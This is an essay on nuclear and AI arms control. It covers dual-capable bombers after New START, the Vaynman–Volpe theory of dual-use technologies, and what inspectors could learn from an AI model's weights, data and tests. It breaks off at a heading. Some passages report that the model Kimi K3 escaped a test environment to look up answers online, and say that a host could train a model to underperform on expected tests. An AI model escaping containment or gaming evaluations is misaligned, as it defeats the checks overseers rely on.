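New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted. President Putin had offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits for another year. Axios reported last-minute talks on doing so, but neither president had approved an arrangement. In April, Gebara (2026) told Congress in written testimony that the two countries had entered an unconstrained environment.

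Within days of the expiry, Air Force Global Strike Command said it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. At the time, 30 of the Air Force's 76 B-52Hs were conventional-only.

Restoring nuclear capability to the converted B-52s appears to be easy. An official in the B-52 programme office called it "relatively easy" (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026, *After New START*). The Air Force put the cost at $4.5 million, or about $150,000 for each of about 30 bombers (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had predicted that it would cost "a great deal of money", which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's figure unless he was including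 the wider cost of keeping nuclear units trained and certified.

A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 allows, but does not require, the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear capability once New START is no longer in force. If it does so, it must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. TWZ found in February 2026 that the government had announced no specific plans to change its nuclear forces. In April, General Stephen Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, sent the Senate a statement on the command's bombers, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis 2026). Its passage on the B-52 covers spare parts, new engines and a new radar but does not mention restoring nuclear capability. The public record up to then shows that the Air Force was ready and had legal authority to restore the bombers, but shows no order to do so.

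Restoring the 30 bombers would expand American nuclear forces less in the short run than Scappatura and Tanter argue. They call the expansion substantial because it would raise the number of cruise missiles that the B-52s could carry from 920 to 1,520. But by their own figures, the United States has only about 500 of these missiles for the B-52, which is authorised to use no other nuclear weapon. The 46 bombers that are already nuclear-capable could carry all of them. The extra bombers could matter more later, because spreading the missiles over more aircraft would make them harder to destroy on the ground and a replacement missile is due around 2030.

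Russia had warned that the changes could be reversed. While the treaty lasted, the American reply was reasonable, because inspectors could return and check for signs that the Air Force had put the parts back. Those inspections ended with the treaty, but the wiring and the bombers remained. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, called the arrangement "a hedge against future uncertainty". It probably made the limits easier for the Air Force to accept, and it gave Russia a reason to value them less.

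Conversion worked for as long as it did because there were only 41 bombers, the Air Force altered them at a few known places, and both governments wanted the treaty enough to accept some doubt. The time needed to reverse the conversions provided only limited protection. Nothing in the list of alterations suggests that restoring a single bomber would take long, although Congress allowed almost four years for the whole group.

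### Accepting a declaration: the Backfire

The Tu-22M, which NATO calls the Backfire, is a Soviet-designed bomber that can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. In the SALT II talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether it was a heavy bomber, which would count toward the treaty's limits, or a medium one, which would not. The Soviet Union said it was for targets in Europe, Asia and at sea. American critics replied that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way and landed in Cuba. American intelligence agencies disagreed about its range.

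The negotiators settled the matter with a promise outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling in flight. The Soviet Union also promised not to increase production, and Brezhnev confirmed that this meant no more than 30 aircraft a year. Carter answered that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

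The Soviet assurance about the Backfire was better than Zia's assurance about Pakistan's nuclear programme because parts of it could be checked. American satellites could watch the factory at Kazan and count new bombers at their bases. To refuel in flight, a Backfire would need a probe that sticks out from its nose, and crews would have to practise with tankers. The part about intentions was worth little by itself, because a Soviet commander could have sent an unmodified Backfire on a one-way flight to North America.

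The solution's drawbacks were mostly political. Opponents of SALT II in the Senate treated the Backfire as proof that the treaty favoured Moscow, and a written assurance from Brezhnev was never likely to persuade them. But both sides found the solution useful enough to repeat. When they signed START in 1991, the Soviet Union again declared that it would not give the Backfire intercontinental range. It also declared that it would keep no more than 300 of the bombers in its air force and 200 in its navy.

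The Soviet Union removed the refuelling probes, and the aircraft's later use has mostly matched the promise. Russia, for instance, has used Backfires to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. But the promise may not have restrained anyone, since Soviet planners already had other aircraft and plenty of missiles with which to attack the United States. A declaration was enough here because the Soviet Union had little to gain by breaking it. Removing the probes was also reversible. START expired in 2009, and an upgraded Backfire that first flew in 2018 reportedly has a refuelling probe again.

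### Leaving the fighters out

When the SALT talks opened in 1969, Soviet negotiators tried to include short-range dual-capable aircraft by proposing to define a strategic weapon as any nuclear weapon that could reach the other country's territory. That definition would have covered American fighter-bombers at European bases and on aircraft carriers, but not Soviet aircraft and missiles that were aimed at Western Europe and could not reach the United States.

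The definition was self-serving, but the worry behind it was sound. A nuclear bomb from a fighter in West Germany would have done as much damage to a Soviet city as one from a B-52. The United States objected that these aircraft defended allies and had mostly conventional missions. Limiting them would have reduced NATO's conventional air power, which was obviously in the Soviet Union's interest. The United States refused, and in 1974 Brezhnev dropped the demand as part of an outline agreement with President Ford at Vladivostok.

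The issue came back in the INF talks, which began in November 1981. The Soviet Union proposed that each side reduce its medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe to 300, and it wanted British and French weapons to count on the Western side. It calculated that the two sides were roughly equal at the time. American officials reached a very different total and objected that the Soviet count omitted many of the Soviet Union's own fighter-bombers. Each government could produce the balance it wanted by choosing which dual-capable aircraft to include. The 1987 treaty avoided the argument by covering only missiles.

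None of the other four solutions suited fighters well. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had thousands of them, and a squadron could move to another country within hours. Counting them all as nuclear would have made no sense for an air force like Denmark's. A visible mark would have been technically simple but would have shown an enemy which aircraft to attack first. Inspectors would have had to examine wiring and software on busy front-line bases, where they would also have learned a good deal about conventional air defence.

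States eventually limited fighters as conventional weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, allowed each group 6,800 combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. An F-16 counted as one aircraft whether or not it had nuclear equipment. The rule worked because both groups wanted to reduce the risk of a surprise attack, and because inspectors only had to recognise the type of aircraft and count. The counts did not show which aircraft had nuclear roles. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

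Short-range nuclear weapons themselves have only ever been limited by informal promises. In the autumn of 1991, President Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, each announced deep cuts in them. NATO also decided to remove about half of the American bombs in Europe. The announcements took weeks, while a treaty would have taken years, and led to the withdrawal of thousands of warheads. But they included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia can say exactly what it kept. Gebara estimates that Russia now has about 2,000 tactical nuclear weapons and says that it is preparing facilities for nuclear-capable aircraft in Belarus.

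American officials have since wanted a new treaty to cover these weapons. Russia responded that it would then insist on discussing American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019. Neither side has agreed to what the other wants covered.

The omission left the two governments with no agreed way to settle doubts about a particular fighter. For the B-52s, Russia could demand a demonstration, read serial numbers and take its complaint to a joint commission. But when Lavrov complained about the F-16s for Ukraine in 2023, no treaty entitled Russia to inspect one for nuclear wiring or obliged the United States to show that the wiring was missing.

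## Why some dual-use technologies can be controlled and others cannot

Arms control has an uneven record with technologies that have civilian uses. States have agreed to limits on battleships and long-range missiles but none on cyber weapons. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute much of this unevenness to the technologies themselves. Their theory builds on an earlier paper by Andrew Coe and Vaynman about the risks a state takes when it lets inspectors in.

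### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive for everyone in them, so rivals often have reason to agree on limits. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. It argues that states refuse because inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also find weak points in a state's defences.

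Their model has two states, one that may secretly arm and one that watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep an agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, G is what the state gains if it does, and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the other side finds out about the effort. The other side always learns of a success and detects an unsuccessful effort with probability τ, which depends on how closely it can monitor.

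Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 50, the cost 1 and the reward 10. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as τ is at least 33 per cent. If faster arming raises the chance of success to 15 per cent, τ has to be at least 59 per cent.

Monitoring therefore has a maximum level as well as a minimum. More access reveals more secrets, and at some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them, either to attack or to arm itself, than by keeping the agreement. If that point is 50 per cent in the example, the two states can make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

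Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the trade-off can prevent a deal. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could have confirmed this only through very intrusive inspections. Washington was also covertly trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal weapons work. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

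Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, which might have led France to doubt British promises of protection.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. The harder it is to tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, the more monitoring a state needs. They judge this distinguishability by four attributes:

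- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has. A microbe can be the same organism whether a laboratory wants it for a vaccine or a weapon.
- **Development path.** A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the civilian and military paths overlap almost to the end.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s the superpowers launched space rockets from large above-ground centres and kept military missiles in underground silos at isolated sites.
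- **Speed of conversion.** A civilian transport helicopter does not easily become a gunship, because the recoil of guns and the blast from rockets could damage it in flight. Some civilian drones need only a few changes before they can drop munitions.

Integration affects how much monitoring a state can safely accept. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of a technology's uses, and marginal cost, which is the cost of making and using one more unit. Marginal cost matters because cheap technologies spread more easily.

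Drone inspections show why integration matters. An inspector examining armed drones at a military base might learn about weaknesses that other military drones share, and about whatever else is there. A visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal how many military drones the factory could build in a war, which would help an enemy decide whether to bomb it. The visit could also expose trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system.

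Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but few civilian ones, such as avalanche control. Only a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

Combining the two dimensions gives four cells:

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
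| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Wide use** | Inspections are risky but states need fewer of them. Example: warships | States need inspections they cannot tolerate. Example: cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell the "dead zone".

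### The test on 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24, five of which changed enough over time to need two entries, making 29 cases. For each case they wrote a short history, scored each dimension as high or low, and recorded whether states had reached an agreement and, if so, how they monitored it.

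| Cell | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishable, narrow use | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | 3 |
| Distinguishable, wide use | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | 1 |

The form of arms control agreements matters as much as their number. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because spies could recognise a battleship under construction. Controlling nuclear technology required inspectors, and states accepted them partly because a visit by the International Atomic Energy Agency to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

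Satellites moved from the category of dual-use technology that is easiest to control to the one that is hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and the same craft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In one round, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was not one. The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that inspections could help but would disclose too much.

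The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as moderate support for the theory because states managed to ban the weapons but not to set up a system to verify the ban. States reached no agreements on early rifles, hypersonic vehicles or the long-range rockets of the 1960s, all technologies that are hard to distinguish but narrow in use. Three of the 16 agreements on distinguishable, widely used technologies (those on airships, railway guns and torpedoes) were imposed by victors on defeated countries, so they are weak evidence of what rivals will accept voluntarily.

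### How much the test proves

The sample of twenty-nine cases is small and unevenly spread, and the pessimistic prediction about the dead zone is based on just five of them. One of the five, motor vehicles, may be a weak example because states had little reason to want a limit on lorries.

Vaynman and Volpe also scored the cases themselves. They rated 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral, and found none that contradicted it. This could mean that the theory is very good or that its categories are flexible. The case of early rockets suggests some flexibility. It falls in a category where the theory describes the obstacle as severe but surmountable, yet they count the failure to surmount it as strong support.

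A more serious problem is that *Dual Use Deception* gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores in its results table but classifies them differently. Both have narrow military use and wide civilian use, and the two uses are hard to distinguish. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the more hopeful cell, where its treaty, with intrusive inspections, counts as a success. They explain that chemical weapons have only a niche military role, but they gave biological weapons the same military score. If both technologies belonged in the dead zone, that cell would contain a treaty with working inspections, and the forecast for other technologies there would be less bleak.

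The two papers that Vaynman co-wrote also disagree about aircraft between the world wars. The later one scores civilian and military fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. In the earlier one, Coe and Vaynman wrote that interwar governments could not separate civil from military aviation well enough to limit air forces, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Changing the score for the interwar years would help the theory, since it would add a failed negotiation to the dead zone.

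The papers also differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the rockets themselves, which had become easy to sort into military and civilian types by 1971. The two changes happened within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

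To their credit, Vaynman and Volpe published their scoring rules and case histories, which lets readers find these problems. They also left out technologies such as semiconductors and electricity, which states had little to gain from limiting anyway. Including them would have added many apparent successes in the dead zone and made the theory look better than it is.

### Politics as a rival explanation

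Many specialists would start with what governments want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that opponents with hostile aims will not limit the weapons those aims depend on. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments have pursued agreements for disarmament, stability or their own advantage, often for several reasons at once.

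In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman, who helped create the theory, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when an adversary's domestic politics are in flux. A new leader or public unrest makes rivals less sure that the adversary will cheat, which gives them a reason to risk an agreement, provided it includes close monitoring.

The best evidence that technology matters apart from political relations comes from talks that the same governments held at the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. In December 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, but another attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons failed over the next two years. Hostility between the two countries cannot easily explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite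 weapons.

However, a government may want one weapon more than another and cite verification as a respectable reason for refusing a limit. The Reagan administration wanted missile defences, so it may have had motives other than verification for keeping its options open in space. The standard for adequate verification is also partly political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven; no seismologist had calculated either number.

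Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, and the evidence supports that. Politics is probably a better explanation than technology for when rivals negotiate, but technology helps explain which weapons they can limit and how they verify those limits.

### Where the F-16 and AI models belong

Vaynman and Volpe place fixed-wing aircraft among the distinguishable, widely used technologies. Combat aircraft have no close civilian equivalent, and even military transports based on airliners are heavily modified. The treaties on aircraft fit this category well. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could look.

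But this placement concerns the difference between military and civilian aircraft. Observers of the F-16 have struggled to tell a conventional F-16 from a nuclear one, and both of those roles are military. Vaynman and Volpe do not score that difference. They rate cruise missiles, for instance, as easy to distinguish, although a Tomahawk can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. They treat its choice of warheads as a sign of wide military use, which belongs under integration.

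We can adapt the theory by replacing "civilian" with "conventional". The F-16 then scores low on distinguishability, because nuclear-capable and conventional-only F-16s look alike and a government can change the role of an aircraft equipped for nuclear weapons with an order. Integration is high, because F-16s do much of the everyday work of the air forces that fly them. This puts the F-16 in the dead zone, which fits the absence of any treaty on its nuclear role. The B-52s were equally hard to tell apart by their wiring, but there were far fewer of them, and New START could cover them. Two examples chosen after the fact are weak support for the adapted theory, but they suggest that the same reasoning works when both uses are military.

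AI models can serve both civilian and military users without adaptation. They score low on all four attributes of distinguishability, since a hospital and a targeting staff can run identical copies in the same data centre, and an operator can switch a copy from one use to the other by sending it different requests. Integration is high and rising, and making another copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

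Vaynman and Volpe reach the same conclusion in a short passage at the end of their article. They expect any sign of military use to be buried inside the software, and they expect states to refuse access to it for fear of exposing other military systems or commercial products. They call the challenges of controlling AI "insurmountable". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies both theories and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Alan Hickey applies the 2023 theory to general-purpose models in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024).

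"Insurmountable" is too strong for the evidence. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, because the rules excluded anything that only enables or improves other weapons, so the claim is a forecast from five cases, at least one of which is doubtfully classified. Still, there are good reasons to expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that inspectors have verified nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind the weapons. AI inspectors might have to examine the model or its code, which is the valuable research.

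Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to set rules for behaviour than to limit AI capabilities. A state could then watch for the effects of a forbidden act, such as an attack, without inspecting anyone's software, but it would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### When the other users are civilians

Dual-capable aircraft can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and air forces operate them in both roles. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them for non-military purposes, so verifying AI differs from verifying these aircraft in more than the amount of inspection needed.

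Banning an entire technology is the simplest treaty solution, but it does far more harm when civilians use the technology too. When the INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, the losses fell on two military establishments. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1930s, when the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but civilian businesses would have lost their lorries. A ban on every AI model that could help a targeting staff would likewise take models away from hospitals and software firms. A government can also end doubts about its F-16s by giving up their nuclear role and keeping the aircraft, but it cannot end doubts about AI by giving up the civilian role.

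Large numbers also make small error rates matter. If a check on how people use AI wrongly flagged one civilian in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alarms among a billion users, and investigators would have to look into all of them or ignore some. A check with the same error rate would almost never give a false alarm among Belgium's 54 F-16s.

Drones show how civilian use can make a technology harder to control. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian drones as easy to tell apart before 2006, because hardly anyone but armed forces and intelligence services had drones. In 2006 American regulators issued the first commercial licence, and by 2019 they had issued more than 1.1 million. Civilian and military models grew more alike, and states reached no new agreements to limit them. An export control arrangement from 1987 remained in place, but by 2012 it covered only 7 per cent of drone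 systems.

States can sometimes agree to control a technology that has many civilian users. Industries throughout the economy use chemicals, and chemical companies had trade secrets to protect when states negotiated the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. The companies pressed for limits on the inspections, but the treaty still has an intrusive inspection system. It helped that chemical weapons were a small and separate part of most armed forces, whereas armies are likely to use AI for many tasks.

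Civilian ownership can make a technology easier to control. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a state when the sites belong to private firms with no role in national security, because there are fewer military secrets to find. A data centre that served only hospitals and shops would meet that condition, although its owners and customers would have secrets of their own. But a rival would most want to inspect data centres that also served military targeting staff, and these would not meet it.

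## What inspecting an AI model can show

Suppose a state let a rival's inspectors examine one of its AI models as closely as they liked. According to a simple argument, they still could not find out whether the model was civilian or military:

1. The same weights can serve both uses.
2. The weights hold no record of who ran them or why.
3. An operator can adapt a model quickly and cheaply by changing its instructions, connecting it to other tools or fine-tuning it.
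4. Examining the model therefore reveals what it can do but not what it is for.

Inspecting a general-purpose AI model that nobody has adapted shows little about whether it is put to civilian or military use. Inspection can show more when someone has trained the model for military work, because that training leaves traces in the weights and usually in the files kept with them.

In an imagined country, the agriculture ministry uses an AI model to survey crops in satellite images, and the army uses another to find vehicles in them. Both started from the same image model, which had learned to recognise objects from a very large collection of pictures. The ministry fine-tuned its copy on images in which people had outlined fields of wheat and barley, and the army fine-tuned its copy on images in which people had drawn boxes around lorries and tanks. Alan Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* describes a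 similar case, in which a model with general skill at recognising objects is fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data so that it can detect movements of an adversary's missiles.

### Do the premises hold?

Whether the same weights can serve both civilian and military uses depends on the task. A language model that summarises crop reports can also summarise intelligence reports, and civilian and military laboratories may well want the same model for research. Hickey points out, however, that drones need spatial navigation more than general analysis, and that a small aircraft can carry only a small computer, so a drone's model is unlikely to be the one used in an office assistant. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that models built for one military purpose do better at it than general ones, and give this as a reason why AI companies have helped armed forces to fine-tune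 commercial models on military data.

Adapting the software is quick and cheap. An operator can change a model's standing instructions in minutes and connect it to a new database in perhaps a few days. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of specialised text, about 1,800 times fewer. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips. Good training material can cost more than the computing. The paper cites a cost of over $200,000 for one collection of specialised documents and tests, which a defence ministry could easily afford.

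The crop model could probably learn to find vehicles within days, but a working military system takes longer because an army has to test the model, fit it into its existing systems and train people to use it. The model would not be ready to guide strikes that soon unless the government skipped most of the testing.

### Traces of training in the weights

Training changes a model's weights, and researchers can partly work out from the changes what the training was about. The weights hold no record of ordinary use.

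Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned language models. They gave each model and its original version the same random web text and recorded the numbers each produced in its middle layer while reading the first five tokens. They subtracted one set from the other and averaged the result over 10,000 texts. The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, for instance, it translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

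If the method also works on image models, which Minder and colleagues did not test, an inspector could compare the army's model with the original and find signs of vehicles. But a transport ministry that counts traffic might have a model with similar signs. Signs of missile launchers would be stronger evidence of military use. The army could probably hide them, though, because mixing unrelated material into the fine-tuning removed most of the traces, although in some cases it also made the model learn its task less well.

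*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searches public web text for documents that match the change. A model trained on those documents sorted news stories with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and a target benchmark of 88 per cent. The method finds public documents that resemble the training data, so it would give an inspector only an indirect idea of secret material. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different subjects in the fine-tuning data. Its tests include GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards.

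The reliability of these methods in an inspection is hard to judge. Some compare weights and others compare a model's internal activity. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had never tested the two approaches against each other and had scored them differently, so the published figures are not comparable. An inspector who found no military traces would therefore struggle to say how much confidence to place in that result.

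### An inspector with full access

Now suppose the imagined country gives an inspector the weights of both satellite models, all the data, the test results and the surrounding software.

The inspector could run the models on sample images to measure how well each one maps wheat and finds vehicles. The army's model would probably be better at finding vehicles, but the ministry's might still be fairly good at it, since it would have kept much of the original model's ability. In any case, skill at finding vehicles is weak evidence of military use because traffic planners want it too, so the likelihood ratio in the odds calculation would be fairly close to 1.

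Inspecting the original training data would add little because the data is so broad. It would also offer little reassurance, since a model may gain military uses from entirely civilian data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that personal data collected for advertising or search can also support surveillance and target lists.

The fine-tuning data would be much more useful to the inspector, since somebody chose and labelled it for a purpose. Kolja Brockmann, who studies export controls at SIPRI, writes that structuring and labelling data often gives it "a growing degree of intentionality". Labels for six types of missile launcher would make the purpose of the army's images fairly plain, but a single label, "vehicle", would not. The army could also delete the launcher images after training and show the inspector the rest. The inspector could then repeat the fine-tuning on the remaining images and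 check whether the result performs like the army's model. This would be slow, but a large gap in performance would suggest that some data was missing.

Test results show what the developers cared about. Developers of a crop survey model, for example, have no need to test it on vehicles under camouflage nets. Inspectors can also run their own tests, as governments already do with commercial models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Forkast, a news site, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The model's safeguards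 did not stop it from trying. These tests measure what the model can do, but they do not show whether a particular user would be attacking a network or checking its defences.

Test scores can also mislead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test's closed environment and looked for the answers online. A host that wanted to hide its model's abilities could instead lower the scores, by fine-tuning the model to do badly on the tests the host expected.

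The surrounding software may be the best evidence of what a model is equipped to do. The ministry's system would turn images into tables of hectares under wheat, while the army's might send coordinates to a targeting database every few minutes. The sharpness of the images is also evidence. Many crop surveys can use images in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, and a lorry would not fill one pixel. A system that receives only these images cannot find single vehicles, however good its model is. But software is easy to change. The army could disconnect the database before the visit and reconnect it afterwards, and the inspector would need records of past use to notice.

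### Hickey's ratings

*The GPT Dilemma* rates how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military use at each stage, from a model's inputs to its deployment.

| Stage | Component | How easy it is to tell civilian from military use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models become more general |
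| Capabilities | Knowledge of particular fields | Falls as models improve in key fields |
| Capabilities | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| System | Software | Medium |
| System | Information environment | Medium |
| System | Hardware | High |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises if civilian and military versions are more specialised |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls if civilian advances carry over into military ones |

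The "information environment" covers AI's general effect on what outsiders can learn. Models make false information easier to produce, but they also help analysts search satellite images and documents for signs of military activity. Hickey does not know which effect will be larger.

Hickey rates software and hardware higher than algorithms and data because software and hardware are closer to a particular use. The imagined inspection fits this pattern except for fine-tuning data. Hickey rates data as low overall, but also says that fine-tuning data reveals more about its owner than the original training data does. Fine-tuning data should have its own rating, perhaps medium for images of vehicles in general and high for images of missile launchers. The article discusses a model's weights under algorithms, and the "very low" rating now seems slightly too pessimistic for weights, at least when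 an inspector has the original model for comparison. All the ratings are Hickey's own judgements, and the article gives no scoring rules that others could apply.

Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models, perhaps starting with allies. This could reduce surprises about how capable a rival's AI is. As a check on how models are used, it has the same weakness as the tests of Kimi K3. Hickey acknowledges that it would be difficult to confirm which model a weapon runs, since its owner can easily change the software.

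Parts of Hickey's article are now out of date. In July 2024 Hickey judged that the military integration of general-purpose models was "very limited" because they were not reliable enough for many military jobs and were costly to introduce. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists several AI systems for command and targeting that armed forces had deployed by the end of 2024, including the American Project Maven and Israel's Lavender. Not all of these count against Hickey's judgement. Lavender, for instance, is not a general-purpose model, as Khlaaf and colleagues note. But the trend since then is fairly clearly towards more military use, and Brockmann writes that arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data for their products.

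Hickey also took some comfort from American companies making all the leading models, because their rules on use could limit military applications. It is no longer safe to assume that all the leading models are American. Constantin reports that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 per cent on a test of AI coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 per cent. Moonshot also releases its weights, so people who download them can run the model without Moonshot's supervision.

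### Models built for military work

The strongest objection to the four-step argument is that many armed forces order special versions of civilian models rather than using them unchanged, and a special version is evidence of military use.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two language models that developers had demonstrated for command work, targeting and summarising reports. Defense Llama comes from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT from China's People's Liberation Army. Both build on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets anyone download. This supports the claim that the same weights can serve very different users, since two rival armed forces started from the same civilian family. But the adapted models are separate files, trained further on military material. An inspector who had both Defense Llama and the Llama model it came from could look for traces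 of that material.

Some companies themselves make versions of their models for governments. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said the models refused less often when working with classified material. An inspector could in principle detect this difference by giving the ordinary and government versions the same requests, but the agencies would probably not allow this.

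Arms manufacturers leave evidence in their data too. Brockmann reports that many of them collect and label their own training data or pay someone to make a private data set. Such data helps export officials decide whether software is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled weapon. A basic learning algorithm rarely fits that description, because almost every AI system uses the same ones. Transfers are hard to detect because a company can send a model or data set abroad over the internet, bypassing customs.

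Inspection can sometimes show that a model is military, but it is much worse at ruling out military use, because an army can also use an ordinary commercial model. Finding Defense Llama on a server would be strong evidence of military work, but finding only the standard Llama would be weak evidence against it, just as a lack of activity at a bomb store is weak evidence against a nuclear mission. Even finding a military version would not show exactly how it is used, since a defence ministry could use one only to summarise supply reports.

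The value of this evidence will depend on whether armed forces continue to need special models. They probably will for drones and for recognising particular weapons in images. The need may shrink for planning, programming and office work, because developers are training single models to do more kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes training one model on hundreds of fields together and reports gains in every one. If a standard model is good enough for targeting staff, they can avoid both the cost of a special version and the evidence it would leave.

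### Can a capability be taken out?

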